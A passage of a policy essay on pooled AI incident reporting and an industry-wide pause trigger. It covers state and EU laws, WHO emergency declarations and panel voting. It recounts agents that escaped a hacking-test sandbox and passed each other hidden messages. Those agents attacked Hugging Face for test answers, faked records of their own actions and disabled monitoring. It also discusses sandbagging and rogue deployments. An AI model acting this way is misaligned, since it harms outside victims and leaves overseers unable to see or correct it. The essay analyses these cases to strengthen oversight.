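4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The law's fines apply only to these large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

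Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. This will be the closest thing yet to a pooled incident count, but a yearly figure is too slow for a tripwire. The report could also miss some incidents, because the office may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, even if California then receives no reports.

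New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Companies will often have to report the same incident to both states. If both publish anonymised totals, adding them together will count some incidents twice.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to property. The European list is broader than California's in that a cybersecurity breach can count even if nobody is hurt.

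### Voluntary channels

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This can help one company avoid another's mistake, but the public doesn't see how many reports members share, and a member that withholds information faces no penalty.

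METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to an industry-wide view. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

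The companies had no veto over the joint report, but each could redact information about itself. Any time before it approved the information METR would publish, a company could also leave the study without the public finding out. METR writes that it wanted to keep good relations with the companies, so it contested few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend or that mattered little to its conclusions. It acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Silent exits would be a serious fault in a collective tripwire, because the industry's total would fall if a company left just as its incidents were rising.

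Governments may also exchange reports. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline is useful for warning the other side about a single emergency, but it is a poor way to count routine incidents across many companies.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much a company's first report can leave out. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. They then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

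Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible and said they had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. It did not state how many agents took part or mention that they had communicated. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement (Fortune, 2026). In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used four accounts on other services. In August, OpenAI told a security conference that agents had been using message boards during training since May. It published a full technical report on 26 August.

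On the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) added three main findings:

- **Scale.** About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.
- **Motive.** Many agents had already worked out the hidden codes. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.
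- **False records.** In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. These were small trials of a method for fooling the scorer.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also discusses the scorer but still calls the search for solutions a primary driver of the incident.

METR's investigation had limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact any non-public information. They could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of its safeguards. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including identifying which training runs caused the behaviour, could take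 weeks or months.

Access improved METR's findings. The first dataset METR received was incomplete. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI invited its researchers back and gave them a much fuller dataset, and they substantially revised their report. If they had published after the two days originally planned, their account would have been less accurate.

In November, California sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all these incidents. The company had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab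 has identified the same challenge and that its own response had been extensive and transparent, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

A count of 80 would exceed an industry-wide limit of 40 incidents, while a count of 27 would not. The comparison is rough because the 80 may cover more than one quarter, but one company's choice of what to disclose could still decide whether everyone has to stop.

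### Narrow definitions

A company can report honestly and still leave out most of what matters if the definition of a reportable incident is narrow enough. The Hugging Face attack may not even count as a critical safety incident in California. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which seems to rule out the first three types. Whether it fits the fourth, which concerns deception, is arguable. Some agents faked their records, but METR found that they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI could also point out that this happened during a test, although the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

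According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments made shortly before the law passed narrowed the definition, limiting some types of incident to those that actually result in harm. If a tripwire used this definition, its count would probably stay near zero until people had died. A useful definition would include near misses, such as an agent that breaks out of its sandbox but does no damage.

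### Incidents that nobody looks for

California's 15 days begin when a company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. It can also be unclear when a company has discovered something. OpenAI's technical report describes three missed chances:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.
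- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the software store with administrator rights. OpenAI fixed the known weaknesses and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time. This looks more like poor communication than concealment, but either would have kept the incidents out of an industry total. The companies could agree to count the reporting deadline from when any employee or automated monitor records an incident, even if managers have not heard of it.

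Accounts also differ on how OpenAI learned of the main attack. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and informed the company. The complaint states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. An agreement that penalised late reports would need someone with access to internal records to settle such disputes.

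Better monitoring may not be enough, because agents can interfere with it. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An honest company could therefore submit a false count without knowing it.

### Late reports

Even a complete report can arrive too late to affect the total. Agents at OpenAI gained internet access in May and took over the software store on 26 June, but the public didn't learn of either incident until August. A second-quarter total published in mid-July would have left both out, which might have kept the industry below its limit.

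SB 53 lets developers correct a report later but does not require them to. A tripwire's rules could require corrections and the recalculation of past totals, so that a crossing still counts if it is discovered after the quarter ends. Otherwise, a company close to the limit could gain by delaying its investigation until the next quarter.

### Weak tests and models that underperform

Indicators based on capability or estimated risk depend on how hard a company tests its models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a difficult hacking task on each independent attempt. A company that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%, while one that allows ten will report 65%. Both figures are true, but the first understates the risk from an attacker who can try ten times.

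Companies' own policies leave plenty of room for weak testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audits. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so actual practice could be better or worse.

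Vague policies also make SB 53 harder to enforce. The law lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own policy, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, it is unclear what counts as a violation. For example, it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate."

A model can also score below its true ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The company might train it to fail certain questions, or the model might underperform without anyone intending it, for example because it recognises the test and has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Either way, a capability index would stay below its threshold while real capability rose.

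The AI Futures Project suggests two checks. Assessors could fine-tune the model by training it briefly on similar tasks. The model should improve quickly if it already has the skill and only slowly if it doesn't. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to underperform. The group expects these checks to work, but they require access to the model and to internal records. The false transcripts at OpenAI show that auditors could not assume every record was accurate.

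### When hiding an incident pays

A company that considers only money will report truthfully if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding

Suppose hiding incidents would save a company from a pause that costs it $200 million, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. To deter the company, the penalty has to exceed $200 million / 0.1, or $2 billion. The table compares this with the penalties the laws allow for one violation.

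| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 10% detection | Share of the $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's unfair-competition law | $2,500 | $250 | 0.0001% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | 0.05% |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | 0.15% |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | $10 million | $1 million | 0.5% |
| EU AI Act, for a company with a turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million | 30% |

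Either state's fine for a single violation would not deter this company, even if it were certain to be caught. Fines can add up, since each hidden incident could be a separate violation, but it would take 2,000 violations at $1 million each to reach $2 billion. The European fine could deter the company if the chance of detection were above one in three. If the chance were 10%, the fine would be large enough only for a company with a turnover above about $67 billion.

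Courts can also take away a company's profits, as California has asked in its case against OpenAI. This helps less than it seems to because a company that escapes detection keeps its profits. Even if a court took back the $200 million whenever it caught the company, any penalty on top of that would still have to exceed $1.8 billion.

The required penalty may be lower in practice. A company usually doesn't know whether its lie will decide if the industry crosses the threshold. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that it will, its expected gain from lying is $50 million, and a penalty of $500 million would be enough. Lawsuits and lost customers also add to the cost of getting caught. But a lie is most likely to decide the outcome when the total is close to the threshold, which is when true figures matter most.

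Legislators are unlikely to approve fines of $2 billion for a missing report, so raising the chance of detection may be easier. If that chance were 80%, the fine would need to exceed only $250 million.

### Embedded evaluators

The most direct way to detect hidden incidents is to place outsiders inside the company. In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in companies across the industry and committed Anthropic to admitting them. The evaluators are to check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

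By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. Anthropic adopted the arrangement voluntarily, but Amodei has called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

Continuing access would have helped at OpenAI, where METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended. An evaluator already there could have seen the alert of 27 June. OpenAI's own staff saw it and let the test continue, so the evaluator's main advantage would have been the freedom to report it to someone outside the company.

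That freedom is hard to secure while a company can choose its evaluators and send them away. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. METR says it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it decided what to publish. Whaling inspectors had a similar conflict of interest when their own governments appointed them. Under a collective tripwire, the certifier could assign evaluators to companies and rotate them, and a company that expelled an evaluator could count as having crossed the threshold.

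Evaluators also cannot read everything, so a small team that covers thousands of agents has to rely on automated searches and samples. If 1% of agent runs contain a serious incident and the team inspects 100 runs at random, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% of runs contain an incident, the chance falls to about 10%. Random checks are good at exposing widespread underreporting but easily miss a rare, grave event.

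### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about incidents before any outsider does. Suppose 20 people know that their company has hidden something, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With that chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter the company in the earlier example would fall from $2 billion to about $312 million. But employees influence one another, so detection may be much less likely at a company where nobody speaks up.

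SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors each quarter.

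These protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the process. An engineer on another team who noticed a hidden incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. If the incident were too minor to meet SB 53's definition, hiding it might not be illegal. A tripwire agreement would therefore need to protect anyone who reports a hidden incident, including contractors.

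The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers, backed by protections and harsh penalties, could be enough to check how companies divide their computing power. Rewards might also help. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the same rule would pay at most $300,000 per violation, which is little compensation for losing a career at a leading AI company.

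### Evidence from outside

Some incidents have victims who can report them independently. Hugging Face detected the attack, began to contain it and announced it before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. A public register of victims' reports would make it riskier for a company to leave such incidents out of its own reports.

Outside reports can also help estimate how many incidents a company has missed or hidden. Suppose victims report 20 incidents caused by company C, and C's own list of 24 incidents includes eight of those 20. C has reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders know about. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, the true number is about 24 / 0.4, or 60.

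The estimate is probably too low, because a dishonest company will take more care to report incidents that outsiders have already seen. The method also doesn't cover incidents that stay inside the company. No outsider would have noticed the agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research computers in July.

### Adding up figures in secret

Companies may also withhold figures because they don't want rivals, customers or the press to see them. Secret sharing, a cryptographic method, removes this reason by letting companies calculate their total without revealing any company's count.

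Suppose companies A, B and C had 9, 4 and 12 incidents. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, which works as long as the total is below 100. Each company splits its count into three parts, choosing two at random and setting the third so that the parts add up to its count. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Last two digits of the sum |
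|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 37 | 58 | 14 | 09 |
| B's count | 81 | 06 | 17 | 04 |
| C's count | 25 | 43 | 44 | 12 |
| Sum of the parts held | 43 | 07 | 75 | 25 |

Each company then adds up the parts it holds and announces only the last two digits of the sum. The three announcements are 43, 7 and 75, which add up to 125. The last two digits give the total, 25. B sees only one part of A's count, 58, which could be part of any count. B can work out that A and C had 21 incidents between them, but not how many each had.

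If B and C worked together, they could find A's count by subtracting their own from the total, but this is true of any published total. More elaborate methods can give away less by revealing only whether the total is above the limit.

The method cannot ensure that companies enter true figures. If C enters 5 instead of 12, the calculation runs without an error and gives 18 instead of 25. If the limit is 20, C's false figure would keep the reported total below it, and nobody would notice. Keeping the figures secret also removes one safeguard, because outsiders can no longer compare C's figure with the incidents they know about.

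A partial solution is for C to give an auditor its incident log and use a cryptographic proof to show that the number it entered in the calculation matches the log. Rivals would still not learn the number, and C could no longer give the auditor one figure and the industry another. But if C never recorded seven of its incidents, the log and the total would both omit them, and the proof would not detect this.

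## Who declares that the threshold has been crossed

Even if every company reports truthfully, the total creates an obligation only once someone judges that the threshold has been crossed and declares it. Suppose the five developers report 43 incidents in total, against the limit of 40. Measuring means producing the figure of 43. Judging means deciding whether the threshold was really crossed, since two companies may have logged the same incident, or one may have just installed a better monitor. Declaring means officially announcing the crossing, which starts the sixty-day pause.

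One body can take the measurements, judge what they show and make the declaration, or several can share these tasks. In Antarctic whaling, the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics added up the catch and announced the closing date, and the rules left it almost nothing to judge. METR measured and judged the risk inside four AI companies in early 2026, but its conclusions did not oblige anyone to act. In international health emergencies, governments supply most of the figures, an expert committee gives its judgement, and one official makes the declaration.

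### Five possible certifiers

| Certifier | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Who could block a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | Full, but only to its own data | High | None | Days | Its executives |
| Joint industry body | What members submit | High | Low | Days to weeks | Any member if all must agree, otherwise a majority |
| Independent evaluators | Up to that of an employee | High, but few people | Depends on who appoints and pays them | Days to weeks | A company that withdraws access |
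| National agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Has to be recruited | From companies more than from politicians | Days to months | The government or a court |
| International panel | What governments and companies pass on | Broad | From any one company or country | Slow unless it meets regularly | Governments that withhold data |

A company knows its own models best, but it cannot see its rivals' figures and would lose money by declaring a crossing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks its rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must also approve. Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if Anthropic both concludes that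 a model has passed its threshold for automated research and removes important information from the public report. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but they cannot stop a release. The policy describes a better arrangement, in which third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

A joint industry body could see everyone's figures, but its members would be judging themselves. If all five companies had to agree, a company about to release a model could block the declaration. Under majority voting, three companies could avoid a pause by outvoting the other two.

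Independent evaluators have less to lose by declaring a threshold crossed. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could certify them, much as it approves the organisations that accredit colleges or inspect ships. Involving outsiders has broad support. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds through deliberation among many groups, and notes that both the companies and the governments at the Seoul summit promised to take advice from trusted outsiders. In a 2023 survey led by Jonas Schuett, 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading AI labs should have third parties audit their models. But experts who support audits may not want auditors to have the power to halt the industry.

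A national agency could demand access instead of asking for it, but the AI Futures Project notes that creating one in the US may take an act of Congress. The group also worries that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A collective tripwire reduces this danger because a declaration stops every company. A government is more likely to delay a declaration to protect its leading companies, as fisheries ministers protect their fleets by setting catch limits above the scientific advice.

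An international panel would be the hardest for any one government to control. The closest working example is in public health.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, an agreement among 196 countries. The current version dates from 2005 and took effect in 2007. An emergency is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The definition contains no number of cases or deaths. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the procedure:

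1. A government must notify WHO of a possible emergency on its territory within 24 hours of assessing it.
2. WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories. It must first ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply.
3. If WHO's Director-General believes that there is an emergency, he or she consults the affected country. They have 48 hours to agree.
4. The Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of experts, including at least one whom the affected country has nominated. If the country agrees that there is an emergency, the committee advises on what to recommend. If not, it also advises on whether to declare one. The country can present its case but cannot postpone the meeting.
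5. The Director-General makes the final decision and does not have to follow the committee's advice.

No country can veto the declaration, but it has little binding effect, because the Director-General's recommendations are advice that lapses after three months unless renewed. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* describes WHO as relying on countries to share information voluntarily before a declaration and to comply voluntarily afterwards.

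WHO had collected unofficial reports since the 1990s, but until the 2005 version of the International Health Regulations, it could not share them with other countries without the affected government's confirmation. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes how WHO worked under that restriction during the outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease. On 27 November 2002, an automated system that scans online news picked up signs of a flu-like outbreak in southern China. China dismissed WHO's request for information. After reports in the Hong Kong press, WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, and China confirmed the outbreak but said it was under control. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, 105 days after the first signal.

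Unofficial sources are often faster than official ones, as well as harder to silence. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 reports of bird flu and swine flu between 2003 and July 2009. ProMED-mail, an email service for disease specialists, published them an average of four days before WHO did. The gap varied widely, and WHO was sometimes first.

An AI certifier that needed a company's confirmation before it could warn others would be as limited as WHO was before 2005. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. A certifier with WHO's present powers could have questioned developers on the first day and, if they refused to cooperate, shared what it knew with the rest of the industry.

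### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

WHO can still be slow when its officials fear the consequences of a declaration. By March 2014, Ebola was spreading in West Africa, in an outbreak that would kill more than 11,000 people. On 4 June, senior WHO staff in Africa suggested declaring an emergency, but an official at headquarters replied that she saw this as a last resort. According to CTV News, a memo to Director-General Margaret Chan on 10 June warned that the affected countries could see a declaration, or even a committee meeting, as a "hostile act". The Emergency Committee first met on 6 and 7 August (WHO, 2014), and Chan declared an emergency on 8 August. That was 65 days after staff had suggested it and almost five months after the outbreak took hold (Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response (Update)*, 2015).

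CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* covers the internal messages, which the Associated Press had obtained. Officials worried about angering the affected countries, harming their economies and disrupting the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. A WHO spokeswoman denied that politics had played a role and said people had misread the documents. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), outside experts whom WHO had appointed, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration and a lack of "independent and courageous decision-making" in the early months.

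The affected countries could not legally block the declaration, but WHO needed their cooperation to fight the disease, which gave them much of the influence of a veto. An AI evaluator that depends on companies for access is in a similar position to WHO. METR, for example, considered whether its findings on OpenAI would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

The Emergency Committee met much sooner for COVID-19, on 22 and 23 January 2020, but its members were divided over whether the outbreak in China was already an emergency. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare one. The committee met again on 30 January, and Tedros declared an emergency that day. Between 22 and 30 January, confirmed cases in China rose from 557 to 7,711. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the definition of an emergency by 22 January.

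Tedros recommended against travel and trade restrictions when he made the declaration, but many governments then ignored this advice. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) describes how Oman's head of disease control passed the advice on to a government committee on 3 February. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China.

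### Countries that hide outbreaks

Travel and trade bans also give countries a reason not to report outbreaks. When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its neighbours banned its food, and it lost about $790 million in food sales and tourism. During the Ebola outbreak, nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. The chair of the Ebola panel said such bans "frighten people out of declaring", according to CMAJ's *Global health response to crises needs reform* (2015).

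*Concealing Disease* examined how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that unwillingness to report caused delays, in addition to any caused by poor countries' inability to detect outbreaks quickly. Building more laboratories would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The clearest evidence comes from meningitis in Africa. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries known to have the disease. From 1996, an international programme offered subsidised vaccines to countries that reported enough cases. Countries therefore had a reason not to report meningitis under the first policy and a reason to report it under the second. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied whether 54 African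 countries reported any cases. Compared with the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting meningitis fell by an extra five percentage points a year under the pilgrimage rule. After vaccines were offered, it rose by about six points a year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes.

The number of countries reporting fell most outside the "meningitis belt", the region where large outbreaks are common. Countries outside the belt could more credibly claim to have no cases. An AI company with few known incidents may likewise find it easier to hide one. However, the fall is less certain when Laxminarayan and colleagues use measles as a control, and the vaccine programme also introduced a standard way of reporting, which could explain part of the later rise.

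*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that WHO's power to publish unofficial reports should make hiding an outbreak less worthwhile. Ge tested this with a model of a country deciding whether to report. In the model, a country with close ties to powerful states can expect more help and fewer bans, so it reports anyway. An isolated country expects strict bans and little help, so it stays silent unless WHO is likely to reveal the outbreak. The new power should so have its largest effect on isolated countries.

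Ge counted WHO's outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and measured each country's isolation by how differently it voted from the US at the United Nations. From 2005, notices about isolated countries rose relative to those about countries that voted more like the US. Ge found no such relative rise for countries that voted differently from China or Russia. Some of the extra notices could reflect WHO's new freedom to publish rather than greater honesty from governments, but the result held when Ge left out notices with no sign of government cooperation.

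A collective tripwire has the advantage that when an AI company reports the incident that causes a crossing, its rivals have to stop too, whereas a country that reports an outbreak faces the bans alone. The company still loses sales during the pause, so the certifier should be able to publish evidence over a company's objection. Help for companies that report early, such as outside security experts, could serve the same purpose as the vaccines.

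Fear of overreaction can also give the certifier a reason to wait. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that declaring an emergency can itself lead countries to impose bans, because WHO has no effective way to penalize countries for doing so.

### What changed in September 2025

Countries adopted amendments to the Regulations in June 2024. These took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries, with a date one year later for four that had rejected an earlier amendment. The United States rejected the new amendments, so they do not bind it.

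The Director-General still makes the decision, but can now also declare a "pandemic emergency". For this higher level, a contagious disease must meet four conditions:

- It is spreading widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
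- It requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

Other changes affect what information WHO shares. If a country refuses to work with WHO on a serious risk, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries, where the old text said only that it "may". When WHO announces a decision, it must also disclose who sat on the Emergency Committee and what evidence supports its recommendations.

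The Ebola panel had instead asked for an intermediate alert, below a full emergency. In January 2020, the divided Emergency Committee also urged WHO to consider one. With only two options, officials who are worried but unsure tend to wait. The higher level does not help, because the Director-General can use it only after deciding that there is an emergency.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

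An automatic trigger takes effect as soon as the indicator passes the threshold, while a discretionary one requires someone to decide. The delays of 2014 and 2020 are an argument for automatic triggers, but the 2009 swine flu pandemic is a reason not to rely on them completely.

WHO declared an international emergency over swine flu on 25 April 2009, the first under the new Regulations. It also had a six-phase scale for flu pandemics, based on where the virus was spreading rather than how ill it made people. Phase 6 required outbreaks in the general population in at least two of WHO's regions. In May, several governments, including Britain and Japan, urged WHO to consider severity before moving to phase 6, since most cases were mild. WHO moved to phase 6 on 11 June, although the virus had arguably met the definition weeks earlier.

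The move had financial consequences because some governments' vaccine contracts took effect at phase 6. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to benefit drug companies, and WHO added to the suspicion by keeping the names of most Emergency Committee members secret until the pandemic was over. A 2011 review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy and the lack of a severity measure. According to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*, the April declaration also drew criticism for causing unnecessary fear. In 2013, WHO replaced the six phases with a looser scale that gives more weight to risk assessment.

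An automatic limit on a capability score could cause the same dispute in AI, since better mathematics alone could push a model over it.

Anthropic has moved from automatic triggers towards judgement. Under its first policy, a model that showed a certain ability to copy itself and operate on its own would have automatically required stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer believed the ability justified the safeguards. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand.

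These are reasonable grounds for discretion, but the company that made the change also benefited from it. The AI Futures Project sees a similar weakness in regulation based on risk assessments, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. With a simple limit on computing power, it is easier to catch an official who takes a bribe to ignore a violation.

### Voting rules for five assessors

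A panel makes discretion less dependent on one person's courage. Suppose five assessors examine the evidence independently, and each has an 80% chance of being right, whether or not there has been a crossing. The chance that at least *k* of them vote to declare a real crossing is

P = Σ C(5, j) × 0.8ʲ × 0.2⁵⁻ʲ, for j from k to 5

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j assessors out of five. For a false alarm, 0.8 and 0.2 change places.

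| Votes needed to declare | Chance of declaring a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 67% |
| 2 | 99% | 26% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

A majority is right 94% of the time, much more often than any one assessor. A panel that requires unanimity misses two out of three real crossings. If a single vote is enough, the panel catches nearly every crossing but raises a false alarm in two out of three cases where the threshold has not been crossed. An intermediate alert could require two votes and a full declaration three or four, so a divided panel could still issue a warning.

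The number of votes required also determines how many assessors a company has to influence to block a declaration. If one assessor always votes against, a panel that requires unanimity can never declare a crossing, while a panel that requires three votes still detects 82% of real crossings.

Even a majority would be wrong too often if the panel voted every month and real crossings were rare. If there is a real crossing in one month out of a hundred, only about 14% of the panel's declarations would be correct. The companies could avoid this by having the panel vote only after a statistical alarm. In the earlier example, the alarm at 18 incidents a month caught 70% of doublings and gave a false alarm in 1.4% of normal months. The panel could then have one of two roles:

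| Role of the panel after an alarm | Chance of declaring a doubling in a given month | False declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes needed to confirm it | 66% | About one a century |
| Four votes needed to cancel it | 70% | About one every 22 years |

Requiring votes to cancel an alarm seems better when a missed danger would be severe, because a pause then takes effect if the panel hesitates. At WHO in 2014, hesitation led to two months without a declaration. The panel should also be able to declare a crossing without an alarm, because the incident count could miss a new kind of danger.

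The AI Futures Project would average the assessors' estimates instead of counting votes. For a collective tripwire, the assessors could estimate the risk from the whole industry. Suppose they put the monthly risk of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12%, and the limit is 3%. The average is 4%, so the industry has crossed the limit, although only one assessor in five thinks so. In a vote, the other four would overrule that assessor, who may have found something they missed. But with averaging, an assessor who wanted a pause could exaggerate the risk to get one. If the most worried assessor's weight were 10% instead of 20%, and the others shared the rest equally, the average would be exactly 3%. The companies should therefore agree on the weights before anyone submits an estimate.

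These voting figures assume that the assessors make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all work from the same company data. Suppose that in 10% of cases the shared data mislead all five, and that in the remaining cases each is right 89% of the time. Each assessor is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 89% of the time instead of 94%. Adding assessors could never raise this above 90%. The combined procedure has the same weakness, because incidents missing from the companies' reports would lower the count and mislead the panel too.

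METR's first dataset from OpenAI was incomplete, and if five teams had received the same files, they could easily have made the same mistakes. A panel would be more reliable if its members gathered some of their own evidence, for example by drawing separate samples of agent logs, interviewing different employees and using different tests. They should also record their votes before discussing them, since an assessor who knows how the others voted adds less information.

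## What each company must do after a crossing

A declared crossing concerns the whole industry, but each developer controls only its own models, computers and staff. If the certifier announces a total of 43 incidents, and company B caused four of them, the response rule must specify what B has to stop, how far it has to cut back and when it may start again. B must be able to carry out these requirements, and an auditor must be able to check that it has.

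### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out an early response rule in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
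4. The developer contains the failed model, investigates the cause and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they reach an agreed safety threshold.

During the pause, developers also withhold related research and restrict access to similar models that customers already use. Under the scheme, developers should not publish frontier models for download, since they could not restrict access to them later. The four versions differ mainly in who holds developers to the pause.

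| Version | Who runs the tests | What enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
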